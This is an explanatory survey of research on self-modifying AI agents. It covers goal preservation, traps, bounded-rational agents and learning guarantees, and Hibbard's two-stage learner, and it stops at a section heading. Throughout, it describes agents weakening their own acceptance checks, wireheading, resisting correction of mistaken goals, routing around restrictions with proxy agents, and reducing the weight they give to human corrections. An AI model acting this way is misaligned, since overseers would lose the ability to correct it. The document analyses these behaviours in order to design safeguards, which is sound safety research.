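# Designs that limit irreversible early errors in self-modifying AI systems

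## What self-modification is and why an early mistake can be permanent

A self-modifying AI system is a computer program that can change its own code, goals, learning rule or decision procedure while it runs. Unlike ordinary software, which programmers edit, it does at least part of the editing itself, and the edited version then makes the next edit. This is appealing because improvements last. Omohundro (2009) points out in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on how advanced AI systems would tend to behave, that a system which speeds up its algorithms or its learning performs better from then on. Mistakes also last, and even a slight change to the system's goals can spoil everything it does afterwards, judged by the old goals.

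In the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat with a staircase, the robot is the agent and the flat is its environment. At each step the robot takes an action, such as driving forward or turning, and receives an observation from its sensors. The history is the sequence of actions and observations up to a given time. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing the next action based on the history. Its environment model is a learned program that predicts observations from actions, such as a bump if the robot drives forward near the sofa. Its utility function scores histories, perhaps by the dust collected, and the robot chooses the actions with the highest expected score according to its model.

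Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) write these definitions as functions in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. A policy takes a history and returns an action. An environment model, which they call a "belief", takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. The utility function gives every step a score between 0 and 1. The value of a whole future is the sum of those scores, with the score at step t multiplied by γᵗ⁻¹. Because γ is below 1, near scores count for more than distant ones.

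These definitions give the agent no way to change itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees through a screen and affects through a controller, and no move in the game can alter his brain. Emmy acts in the real world. She is made of the same material as her surroundings, so her actions can change her, for better or worse. The vacuum cleaner is in Emmy's position, since its code sits on a chip inside the flat it cleans.

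### What a system can change

Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by redefining an action to include both what the agent does to the world and which policy it will use at the next step. An agent that selects its current policy again has not modified itself. Ordinary learning is not self-modification under this definition. A robot that discovers a sofa and steers around it is still following the same fixed rule, "update the map, then drive to where the dust is". Self-modification can be deliberate or accidental. Their examples include a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer. Both end up with a different policy.

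A self-modifying system can rewrite code that serves its goals, such as a slow route planner, or the goals themselves. It can also rewrite its learning rule, for example how often it tries an unfamiliar route or how much one surprising observation alters its model. If it has an acceptance test, the condition a proposed change must meet before it replaces the running code, it can rewrite that too. Changing the acceptance test may have no visible effect at first. Suppose a cleaning robot installs new code only when a trial run collects at least as much dust as before, and an edit shortens the trial from a week to a minute. The robot cleans exactly as it did before, but every later edit is checked by a weaker test.

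Locking the file that holds an AI system's utility function does not effectively lock its goal if the rest of the program can still be changed. Everitt and colleagues observe that, in the standard setting, every policy is optimal for some utility function, namely the one that gives the maximum score whenever the latest action is what the policy prescribes. The rewritten program can therefore behave exactly as a system with another goal would, even though the file is unchanged.

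### Three kinds of permanent error

Some permanent errors happen outside the system. The vacuum cleaner might drive off the top stair, or pull a hose loose and flood the flat below. A learner can make these errors through ignorance, even if its code is sound and it never modifies itself. A bad edit can also cause them.

Other errors damage the system's ability to learn or to notice that something is wrong. Some modifications break the system outright. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent which plans as though its present policy will choose all its later actions is indifferent between leaving itself alone and wrecking itself, because it scores both options equally. Other harmful modifications look like improvements. Exploration usually reduces utility in the short run, and the agent's current model may predict no later benefit, so an agent that maximises expected utility may edit itself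 to stop exploring. Suppose the vacuum cleaner deletes its routine for trying new rooms. If most of the dust is in a spare bedroom it has not tried, it no longer has a routine that would take it there to discover the mistake. *Embedded Agency* describes a related fault in how agents evaluate actions they do not take. An agent that wrongly estimates an action to be bad avoids it, and so never gets the feedback that would have corrected the estimate.

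The remaining kind is a changed goal that the new version defends. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess agent submits its moves as text, and a bug in the interface lets it submit a command that resets its utility function to the constant 1. Every position then has the top score, and the agent's only remaining aim is to stop anyone from changing the function back. In Omohundro's example, a faulty edit or an arsonist's suggestion gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books.

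*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to preserve their goals unless designers explicitly counteract this tendency. A system that maximises one utility function will generally do worse by that function if it later maximises another. Omohundro allows exceptions. For instance, an agent might add a taste for retaliation to its utility function and reveal it, because the threat deters attackers. But the argument seems right for the ordinary case, and it applies whether the goal is good or bad. If a book-loving system became a book-burner by mistake, the same reasoning that had led it to protect its love of books would now keep it from changing back. Goal preservation therefore helps prevent a mistaken change of goal but makes the mistake harder to repair once it has happened.

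### Why early changes carry the most risk

A system predicts the effect of an edit using its current model, which early on is based on few observations. Its knowledge of itself is similarly limited. Omohundro notes that the first versions of a system may hold their goals only implicitly, somewhere in an algorithm. An edit meant to speed up that algorithm can then alter the goal without changing any code that mentions a goal. He expects capable systems to study themselves closely before they edit anything, but that offers less reassurance about the versions that come before them.

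Faults can also be inherited. Each version decides what its successor will be, so a fault in version 3 affects the choice of version 4 and passes to later versions unless something removes it. The earliest version is the least informed, but its choice constrains all the later ones. *Embedded Agency* describes the initial agent as having all the power because it decides which successor to build, while the successor also has all the power because it is much more intelligent.

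An early loss also affects more of the future. Under the discounted sum above, two futures that first differ at step t can differ in value, measured from the start, by at most γᵗ⁻¹/(1−γ). With γ at 0.99, that is 100 units at the first step, about 37 at step 101 and about 5 at step 301. Early losses also matter more without discounting. In a life of 1,000 equally weighted steps, a fault that ruins everything after step 10 ruins 990 steps, compared with 100 for one that does so after step 900.

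An early mistake may do little damage to the outside world, because a young system is weak and its engineers can easily restore it. Later mistakes may even be worse, since a system running a power station can do more damage than one running a vacuum cleaner. But weakness and easy restoration offer much less protection against a lost ability to learn or a changed goal. These faults can go unnoticed in a weak system and cause harm once later versions are strong, when a goal the system defends is hard to change. Engineers can restore an earlier version only if they notice that they should.

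There is little direct evidence on whether early mistakes in self-modification become permanent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports some evidence that early training irreversibly shapes a neural network's inductive biases, the patterns it learns most readily, but says that systematic investigation is lacking. This evidence concerns networks that people train, so it applies to self-modifying systems only by analogy.

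### Traps

The mathematical term for such a mistake is a trap, a state from which no later action can recover the lost value. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines this precisely using regret, the gap between an agent's expected utility and that of the best policy for the same environment. An agent that learns makes fewer mistakes over time, so its total regret grows more slowly than time. Once the agent enters a trap, its total regret must grow at least in proportion to time.

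No learner can be guaranteed to avoid traps in every environment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a research programme on the mathematics of intelligent agents, shows this with two small environments. In one, action A leads to a good state and action B leads to a bad state, and the learner can never leave either. The other environment swaps the two actions. Suppose the learner gets 1 point per step in the good state and 0 in the bad state, for T steps after the choice. A learner that does not know which environment it is in chooses A with some probability p. Its expected regret is (1−p)T where A is the good action and pT where B is. These add up to T, so the expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one environment. Tossing a coin gives exactly T/2 in both, and no strategy can guarantee less. The learner finds out which environment it is in only after making a choice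 it cannot reverse. The paper's version differs only in that the good action keeps the learner where it is and gives reward for as long as the learner repeats it.

The example describes self-modification if A and B are two candidate edits to the vacuum cleaner's sensor code, one sound and one that makes the sensor report a clean floor forever. If the robot cannot tell them apart before installing one, its choice is no better than the coin toss.

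Most learning theory avoids the problem of traps. According to Kosoy, it usually either assumes that the environment has none, or divides time into episodes and then resets the world after each one or ignores earlier disasters. Algorithms with these guarantees explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is tolerable in a simulator, but not on a spaceship or in a surgical operation, which are Kosoy's examples. Giving the learner starting probabilities and asking for the strategy with the best average outcome is not enough either. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states that once traps are possible, even approximating that strategy is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in all cases), even with a small number of simple, deterministic candidate environments.

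The two-environment example is deliberately simple. It rules out a guarantee only for a learner that starts with no relevant knowledge and has no harmless way to get any, so it doesn't prove that real systems are helpless. Kosoy concludes that the knowledge must come from somewhere else, for instance from a human adviser who takes over when the agent is unsure. Harmless sources of information also help, where they exist. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests running programs, since it seems reasonable to assume, as an approximation, that running most programs has no irreversible harmful effects, whereas jumping off a cliff often does. If so, a system can learn a good deal this way before it has to take any risky actions.

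### How small risks add up

Small risks from individual edits can add up to a large risk over a long series. Suppose each edit independently has a 1% chance of doing permanent harm that nobody notices. Over 100 edits, the chance of at least one such harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A check that stops nine in ten of the harmful edits lowers the risk per edit to 0.1% and the risk over 100 edits to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. The check mostly delays the harm, because the risk reaches 63% again after 1,000 edits.

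The 1% figure is illustrative, and the assumption that edits are independent is doubtful because edits from one model share its blind spots. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that ruins every edit, and otherwise all its edits are fine. The risk after 100 edits is then 1%, rather than the 63% that independence would imply. Risk can also fall as a system comes to understand itself. If the chance of harm starts at 1% and halves with every edit, the total risk stays below 2% no matter how many edits are made.

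An edit can also damage the check. Suppose an edit disables the check but does no other harm, so the risk returns to 1% per edit. If this happens after edit 90, the risk over all 100 edits is about 17%. If it happens after edit 10, the risk is about 60%, close to the 63% risk with no check at all.

### Four powers

A system that modifies itself acts on the world, writes code, judges that code by proof, trial or some other acceptance test, and installs it. The code is only a proposal until it is installed. In an unrestricted agent, one program does all four, so a fault anywhere can spread. For example, a program with a bad model may write a bad edit, approve it using the same model, and install it. The modified program then judges the next edit.

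Designs that try to prevent irreversible early errors separate these powers. A learner that cannot yet act cannot drive off the staircase while its model is poor. If the code that writes changes cannot alter the code that judges them, no proposed change can lower the standard for its own acceptance. Making installation a separate step allows for a delay or for a person to refuse the change.

Omohundro argued that if an edit serves a system's goals, a sufficiently intelligent system will treat any barrier to it, such as an operating system that denies access to its machine code, as a problem to solve. He also considered giving the system a revulsion to changing itself, but thought the system might then build a proxy agent to run the modified computations, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and make the changes there. These examples suggest that it is not enough to restrict only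 a system's writes to its own code, because a system can build a proxy through its other actions. For example, a vacuum cleaner with a network connection can put a new program on another computer without changing its own code.

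## What is proved about agents that can rewrite themselves

Omohundro argued informally that capable systems would protect their goals, and other researchers have tried to formalize the argument. Their theorems show that an agent with unlimited access to its own code will keep its goal if it plans in a particular way and always picks the best action. If it sometimes picks slightly worse actions, the guarantee can fail badly.

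Everitt and colleagues describe Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an early example, as an agent that may rewrite any part of its source code at any step, but only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected future utility. If the proof uses the machine's current utility function, the machine will adopt a new goal only when doing so serves the old one.

Hibbard (2012) claimed in *Model-based Utility Functions* that agents able to modify their utility functions will not choose to do so "under some usual assumptions". Everitt and colleagues point out that his proof shows only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Other policies that do modify themselves may score just as well, and an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily could pick one of them. This weaker result holds even for agents that are indifferent to wrecking themselves.

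### Three ways of valuing the future

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, each action also sets the agent's policy for the next step. In a variant, it sets the next utility function instead, and the agent then follows the best policy for that function. The agent can make any change at any step. This exaggerates what a real system could do, but it strengthens any result showing that the agent declines harmful changes, because an agent with less access has fewer opportunities to make them.

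What the agent does with this freedom depends on which utility function it uses to score the future and which policy it expects to follow then. Suppose the vacuum cleaner earns 0.6 points per step for the dust it collects. With γ at 0.99, its future is worth 0.6/(1−0.99), or 60 points out of a possible 100. It then discovers a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. If it ran the command, it would have no reason to clean and would collect perhaps 0.1 points' worth of dust per step by accident.

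A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. By that measure the command is worth the full 100 points, so the agent issues it. Everitt and colleagues prove that this change is optimal for a hedonistic agent in every environment, because no policy can score more than 1 per step.

An ignorant agent, mentioned in the previous section, expects its current policy to keep choosing its actions. It scores the future with its current utility function, so it values both options at 60 points and may take either.

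A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts what the changed version would do. It expects about 10 points if it issues the command and 60 if it does not, so it leaves its utility function alone. The chess agent from the previous section would also keep its utility function if it planned realistically, because it would foresee that its later self would stop trying to win at chess after a reset.

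### Why the realistic agent declines harmful changes

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to will act just as well, judged by the original utility function. Suppose an agent that is choosing optimally considers a successor policy that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so the bad reaction lowers the successor's expected value below that of the original policy, and the agent will not install the successor. The policy it does install is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies at the next step.

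The agent can still change itself in useful ways, for example by installing faster code that behaves identically. Its designers need not add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, which Everitt and colleagues regard as an advantage because it may be hard to write a penalty that forbids harmful changes and allows helpful ones.

The theorem covers only the situations the agent's own choices lead to. A later policy may behave badly in situations the agent should never reach. This is harmless in the model, but less so for a robot whose wheels can slip and put it in a situation it didn't choose. The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with the agent's inputs. A realistic chess agent keeps its utility function, but it might still alter the chess program to report wins.

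The result depends on several other assumptions:

- The first policy is exactly optimal, given the agent's beliefs.
- The agent knows what each modification will do to its later behaviour.
- Modifications do not affect what the agent observes. The edit from the previous section that makes a dirt sensor report a clean floor forever breaks this assumption.
- The original utility function is the right one.

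Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent with the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct that function. If the designers meant the agent to learn its goal gradually, by updating the utility function as it gathers evidence, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning, because any later utility function looks like a mistake when judged by its present one.

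### Agents that make small mistakes

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps this model but drops the assumption of perfect rationality. It studies four imperfections: an agent may choose slightly worse actions than the best available, have a slightly wrong utility function, have a slightly wrong environment model, or discount the future too heavily. The loss from self-modification can grow exponentially over time with the first imperfection, but stays within a fixed limit with the other three.

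Suppose an agent chooses imperfectly, so that its first decision, including its choice of successor, has an expected value at most ε below the best possible. At step t, the agent then loses on average at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹ compared with the best it could still get from that point on. The loss never exceeds 1/(1−γ), which is all the value there is to lose.

The loss can grow because of discounting. At the first step, the agent multiplies a loss at step t by γᵗ⁻¹. If the delay is long enough, even a total loss is discounted to less than ε, and an agent with a margin of error of ε may accept it.

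Suppose γ is 0.99, so the agent can earn at most 100 points, and ε is 1 point. The possible loss is 1 point at step 1, 2.7 at step 101, 20 at step 301 and 56 at step 401. From about step 460, it is the full 100. Cutting ε to 0.1 points delays this by only about 230 steps. An agent that cannot modify itself, and whose every decision is within 1 point of the best, never loses more than 1 point.

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. It follows a chain of policies, each of which installs the next. With the numbers above, the agent acts perfectly for about 460 steps and then chooses the worst action forever. The decisive mistake comes at the start, when the first policy begins the chain, but it doesn't show in the agent's behaviour for hundreds of steps.

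The damage can also come at once, because the limit applies only to the average over what the agent might observe. An agent with a 1-point margin could plan to replace itself with a version that scores nothing if its first observation is one that has a 1% chance. This plan lowers its average score by just under 1 point, but if the observation occurs, the agent loses almost all of its score, starting at its second step.

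The table gives the limits that Tětek and colleagues derive, with examples calculated from their formulas. The examples assume an agent that can earn at most 100 points.

| Imperfection | Largest possible loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of action, up to ε below the best | the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1−γ), on average | ε = 1: 1 point at step 1, 100 from about step 460 |
| Utility function, wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1−γ) | ε = 0.01: 2 points |
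| Environment model, probabilities wrong by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | ε = 0.01: 99.5 points |
| Discount factor too low | fixed by the two discount factors | 0.9 instead of 0.99: about 87 points |

A fixed limit can still be very high. An error of one percentage point in the environment model is enough to put nearly everything at risk. To show that such losses can happen, Tětek and colleagues use an environment where the agent earns 1 point per step until it first makes a bad observation, and nothing after that. One action carries no risk of a bad observation and the other carries a 2% risk, but the agent believes that both carry a 1% risk. If it always takes the risky action, it loses about two thirds of what it could have earned.

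Self-modification does not make that loss worse. An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge makes only changes to itself that look harmless given what it knows, so its successors do no worse than it would have done. The danger for such an agent is an action like driving off the staircase, rather than a rewrite of its own code. It would therefore help to give the agent more knowledge before it acts, but not to lock its code.

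These are worst-case results, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will do this badly. Designers who care less about the distant future have little to worry about, since the total discounted loss is never more than ε. The problem arises when designers discount only to make planning easier and still care how the system behaves years later. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent aware of its own inaccuracy would be more cautious about modifying itself, but observe that its reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

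The analysis also slightly corrects the earlier theorem. When ε = 0, a realistic agent's successors act as well as the original policy with probability 1, but not necessarily in every possible case.

### Edits that destroy the ability to learn

In both of these models, modifications leave the agent's environment model alone. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask what happens when a system edits the machinery it learns with. They first circulated the work as *Utility–Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*. They divide a learner into five parts that it might edit:

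- the update rule, including settings such as how far each new example moves the model;
- the family of predictors it can represent;
- its architecture, meaning how its components connect;
- the machine and memory it runs on;
- the component that selects and approves edits.

The learner sees labelled examples, drawn independently from one fixed source, and has to predict the labels of new ones. A family of predictors is learnable if enough examples guarantee, with high probability, a predictor almost as good as the best in the family, whatever the source. This depends on the family's capacity, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible labelling. For example, a rule that labels numbers by the sign of a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 different numbers, even random ones, so a perfect fit to 20 examples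 is no evidence that the rule will label the next one correctly.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps its guarantee if and only if the set of all predictors it could reach through its edits has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because infinitely many versions, each limited to a single predictor, may together include every possible predictor.

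Suppose a learner fits data with a polynomial and raises the degree by one whenever this increases its utility. Each increase looks reasonable because the learner can fit the existing data at least as well as before. But without a cap on the degree, the learner may end up with a family of polynomials so flexible that no amount of data is enough to ensure it generalizes. The proof that a learner will keep raising the degree until this happens assumes a utility function with an explicit bonus for capacity, which few designers would choose. Without the bonus, unlimited growth is possible but not inevitable.

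The condition is also less informative for real machines than it looks. Any computer with fixed storage meets it, because such a computer can hold only finitely many programs. But a gigabyte of code allows a VC dimension of up to about 8 billion, so the guarantee might require billions of examples. In practice, it matters how large the capacity is relative to the data. Even then, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, large neural networks often predict much better than worst-case theory suggests, so exceeding the cap removes the guarantee but does not mean that learning will fail.

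Shrinking a learner can also do permanent damage. Suppose a learner must find an unknown whole-number cut-off, where numbers at or above it are labelled positive and the rest negative. This family of cut-offs has a VC dimension of only 1. But if the learner moves itself to a machine with a fixed, finite number of memory states, some different cut-offs must leave it in the same state, and it will then label some numbers wrongly. Wang and colleagues show that no amount of data restores the learning guarantee. An edit that saved memory could therefore remove a system's ability to learn a simple task.

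### An acceptance rule with two conditions

The theorem leads to an acceptance test called Two-Gate. To pass, an edit must improve the learner's results on a separate set of validation examples, and the new family of predictors must lie within a larger reference family of limited capacity. The designers choose this reference family before looking at the validation data.

An edit must lower the measured error by at least 2ε_V + τ, where ε_V is the largest likely gap between the measured and true error of any permitted predictor, and τ is a safety margin. ε_V counts twice because the measurements of the old and new predictors may both be off. If ε_V is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error must fall by at least 5 points, which ensures that the true error falls by at least 1. A learner that starts with 20% error and could at best reach 5% can then make at most 15 edits, and with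 high probability each is a real improvement.

The learner can reuse the same validation examples for all its edits, because ε_V covers every predictor in the reference family at once. However, the test rejects many good edits, and even one that lowers the true error by 3 points will usually fail. Halving ε_V takes roughly four times as many validation examples, and a system is likely to have few early on. The guarantee also assumes that the data keep coming from the same source, which is unlikely for an agent whose actions change the data it receives.

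Two-Gate works only if the learner cannot weaken it. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent that maximises utility may have reason to loosen the rule that blocks its edits. They suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every edit to the rule to preserve the capacity limit. If the agent may edit the rule, something must check those edits too, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress.

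### Remaining open to correction

The 2025 paper contains only theory. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) build on it in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, which adds an argument about safety and a small experiment. They argue that a self-modifying agent should not only behave well today but also be teachable, meaning that it can still absorb corrections after any series of permitted edits. For example, an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections might gradually reduce the weight it gives to the corrections. It would still perform well and run its updates, but corrections would have less and less effect.

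The experiment compares two learners on an artificial classification task. The capped learner stops training when its update steps add up to 2.40, and the uncapped one continues to 5.76. Their accuracy on familiar data is almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5% respectively. The gap between test and training loss is 0.030 for the capped learner and 0.058 for the uncapped one. After both receive the same limited correction, accuracy on related examples improves by 0.50 percentage points for the capped learner and 0.44 for the uncapped one.

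This is weak evidence. The reported spreads are ±0.39 and ±0.33 points, several times the difference between the two improvements. Neither learner edits itself. The experiment compares shorter with longer training, so it at most illustrates how a system could become harder to correct without appearing to get worse. Wang and colleagues describe it as a toy study.

Wang and colleagues propose testing correctability directly. Before accepting an edit, developers would give the edited system a fixed batch of corrections and measure how far its behaviour shifts, including on related cases. They would reject the edit if it pushed this response below a set minimum. Developers could also reserve part of the model for corrections, so that ordinary training cannot use it up. Wang and colleagues accept that this may reduce performance somewhat.

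The goal stability that Everitt and colleagues proved conflicts with teachability, so an agent that satisfies their theorem can be impossible to teach. A realistic agent keeps its goal by rejecting successors that would pursue a different one, and those may include successors that accept new goals from people.

### What the theorems imply for design

The reassuring theorem covers agents that do not make early mistakes. It assumes that the first policy is optimal, and each later policy is optimal because the one before it was. A system early in its development is unlikely to meet that assumption, so designers cannot use the theorem to justify leaving out restrictions.

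In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an agent can switch only to policies that have names, so a shorter list of names leaves it fewer ways to change. With one name on the list, it cannot modify itself at all. If the list holds ten policies that engineers have checked, even an agent that chooses badly can do no worse at any step than by following the worst of the ten. This protection does not depend on the agent's judgement, so it suits a system early in its development. However, the agent cannot adopt any improvement the engineers did not think of.

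A list like this is easier to enforce in the model than in a real machine. The model treats self-modification as a separate part of each action, whereas a real system might get round the list through its ordinary actions, for instance with the proxy agents that Omohundro described. Once an agent can plan realistically, it has a reason to resist changes to its goal, including corrections, so outside control over installation is easier to establish before then.

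## Hibbard's two-stage agent, which learns before it acts

Another early restriction is to keep a system from acting until it has learned. Hibbard proposes this in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) because learning what people value takes a powerful AI system, but such a system is safe only if it has already learned those values. He splits the system into two stages. The first, the learner, observes the world and builds a model of it but may not act. The second, the acting agent, starts only when it receives this model, and its utility function comes from the values of the people in the model.

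In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book he first put online in 2014, Hibbard (2015) doubts that having people write down their values instead would work. He cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women, and researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many of the men readily explained why they had preferred it. Hibbard suggests that a program might learn values better from observation than from a list, because translation programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than those that followed linguists' rules.

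### Surrogates that act for the learner

If the vacuum cleaner has never moved, its history contains no example of what happens when it does. The learner needs examples of actions but may not act itself, so Hibbard has many surrogate agents act instead. These are AI systems of about human ability that work independently of the learner and of each other, and they communicate with people in ordinary language and through images. The learner observes these exchanges, along with people's interactions with each other and with physical objects, for a period that its designers set, and then reports a model.

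In the book, each surrogate talks to one person and never to another surrogate. Hibbard argues that this prevents any surrogate from building a model of human society, the knowledge he fears most. A system with a model of how billions of people influence each other could manipulate them on a large scale. The learner does acquire this knowledge but has no way to use it.

The design assumes that the surrogates are safe, so part of the original problem remains as the problem of making them safe. This is probably easier, since a surrogate has to be a harmless conversation partner rather than run the world in everyone's interest. But safe surrogates can teach the learner only so much about disasters, because they avoid the actions that cause them. The learner has to infer the effects of those actions from other evidence, such as learning the danger of stepping off the top stair from a person's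 fall.

### How the learner chooses a model

Each candidate model is a program q that runs in a fixed amount of memory and may use random numbers. P(h|q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in the history h, given the actions in it, and |q| is the program's length in bits. The learner reports the program with the highest value of

P(h|q) × 4^(−|q|)

This is Bayes' theorem with the constant factor left out. The second factor is the probability the learner gives the program before it has seen anything, which is higher for shorter programs. Hibbard uses powers of 4 to keep these probabilities from adding up to more than 1. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so at 4⁻ⁿ each they total 2⁻ⁿ. Adding these totals for every length from one bit upward gives 1.

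Suppose the history has ten observations, eight 1s and two 0s, and actions don't affect them. The program lengths here are invented. A 12-bit program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 would produce this exact sequence with probability 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. Multiplying by 4⁻¹² gives a score of about 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. A 20-bit lookup table that lists the ten observations produces them with certainty, but its score is 4⁻²⁰, or about 9.1 × 10⁻¹³. The 12-bit program's score is about 440 times as high.

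Under this rule, an extra bit of program is worthwhile only if it makes the history at least four times as probable. In the book, Hibbard replaces the 4 with a 2, which he can do because he switches to a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. The 12-bit program would then beat the table by a factor of only 1.7.

With a short history, the learner can choose a model that is too simple. Suppose a 10-bit program outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability. Under the original rule it scores about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, more than the 12-bit program, even if the 12-bit program is the true one. After a hundred observations, eighty of them 1, the 12-bit program would score about 15 million times higher than the 10-bit program. The length of the learning period therefore affects which model the acting agent uses.

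### Why the search is finite

In Proposition 1, Hibbard states that the learner can find the best program in a finite number of steps. Some lookup table always fits the history exactly, and if it is n bits long, it scores 4⁻ⁿ. Any longer program scores less, even if it also fits exactly, so the learner can ignore programs longer than n bits. In the example, it has to check about 2.1 million programs of up to 20 bits. Hibbard starts from Marcus Hutter's universal AI, a theoretical agent that weighs all possible programs together, which no finite computation can do.

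A finite search can still take far too long. If each further observation adds one bit to the lookup table, a hundred observations need a 110-bit table, and there are about 2.6 × 10³³ programs up to that length. A computer that checked a trillion programs a second would take about 80 trillion years. Hibbard acknowledges in the book that the search time grows exponentially with the length of the history and that the procedure is impractical. A real learner could check only a small fraction of the programs and could miss the best one.

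The best-scoring program may also be false, as the coin example shows. Hibbard argues that, for a restricted class of environments, the program the learner picks comes to behave very much like the true one as the history grows. This class excludes environments in which a choice leads permanently to one of two states, like the trap example in the first section. He calls convergence on the true model "purely theoretical" for the real universe, which has far more possible states than any history could cover.

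### Does the learner only report?

In Proposition 2, Hibbard claims that the learner will report its model accurately and take no unintended action. He treats the score as the learner's implicit utility function and the report as its only action. The history is complete before the learner computes anything, so no report can alter it, and the learner can get the highest score only by reporting the highest-scoring program. The history may contain enough information to predict what people will do with the model, but the learner makes no predictions, so it cannot choose a report for its effects. Hibbard admits that the result may seem obvious, but thinks it worth proving because unintended behaviour can be subtle.

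The proof is sound for a learner that follows the rule exactly and reports once. But engineers might want a new model every month and train the learner to make smaller errors over the years. January's report would change what people do, and their behaviour would become part of the history the learner uses in February. Training could then favour reports that make people more predictable, because those reports lead to smaller errors later.

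*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) discusses this worry about systems trained to minimise prediction error. Its solution is to let the predictor model the effects of its own published predictions, but to keep those effects from influencing its training. This is less restrictive than Hibbard's ban on predictions, and a useful forecaster needs to be able to model such effects. For example, a forecast of a bank run may cause one, and a system that could not consider this would often be wrong. The paper also raises the question of whether training might pass through inaccurate and dangerous predictors before reaching an honest one. Hibbard's exhaustive search has no half-trained versions, but any practical substitute probably would have them.

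The ban on predictions applies only to the learner. The reported model is meant for making predictions, and anyone who runs it can find out how people would react to a given message or threat. Proposition 2 does not cover what happens to the model after the report. The word "accurately" also does not mean that the model is true, and a learner that reports the fair-coin program after ten observations satisfies the proposition.

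The Scientist AI proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) resembles Hibbard's learner. It generates theories to explain what it observes and uses them only to give probabilities for the answers to questions. But the paper treats agency as a matter of degree and considers how the system might acquire it through deliberate modification or by accident. Hibbard's learner lacks agency by definition, which makes the proof short but gives little evidence about whether a trained system would match the definition. A system that keeps answering questions also affects the data it sees later, so the argument from a fixed history does not cover it.

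### How the acting agent rates a future

The acting agent chooses actions by expected utility, like the agents in the earlier sections. Its utility function scores its model's estimate of the state of the world, rather than its sensor readings. A vacuum cleaner that maximised "clean" readings could tape over its dust sensor, but one that maximised the estimated cleanliness of the floor would have a reason to leave the sensor alone, because covering it would make its estimates, and therefore its choices, worse. Hibbard stresses that the function must take account of actions as well as observations, since otherwise the agent would ignore that it had covered its own sensor.

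*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that defining utility as a function of the model's state doesn't rule out self-deception, because some such functions directly reward it. A footnote gives Hibbard's reply that his functions are different in spirit. Either way, the choice of function matters, and Hibbard's comes from people's ratings of possible futures.

The model passed to the acting agent includes a simulated version of each person, which the agent can talk to as the surrogates talked to the real person. Hibbard rejects the simplest way of evaluating a future, which is to simulate it and ask the simulated person at the end to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. The agent could get higher ratings by changing the people. A drawing in his book shows an AI system that first earns its reward by helping a man, then operates on his brain so that it gets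 the reward whether or not it helps him.

The design therefore uses ratings from each simulated person as they were at handover. The agent runs two copies of the model. One simulates the future up to the point of interest. The other stays at the moment of handover, where the simulated person explores that future through an interactive display with sound before rating it.

Suppose a robot can either clean a flat or drug its occupant so that any flat seems perfect. The occupant would rate the clean flat at 0.7, both at handover and later. Once drugged, the occupant would rate the dirty flat at 1, so a robot that relied on later ratings would choose the drug. But if shown that drugged future at handover, the occupant might rate it at 0.05, so a robot that relied on handover ratings would clean the flat.

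For a similar reason, the designers fix the list of people at handover. Otherwise the agent could raise the average by creating people who are easy to please. In the book, Hibbard counts anyone who has died by the time of the rating as a 0, because leaving the dead out of the average could reward the agent for the deaths of dissatisfied people. Simulated parents or guardians give ratings on behalf of small children.

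To combine the ratings, the agent first averages each person's possible ratings, weighted by probability, because the model is partly random. It then applies a function that rises more and more slowly to each person's average, and averages the results over everyone on the list. With the function (3x − x²)/2, for example, raising someone's rating from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.125 to their contribution, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.065. The agent therefore gains more by helping people who are badly off.

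### What Hibbard cannot prove

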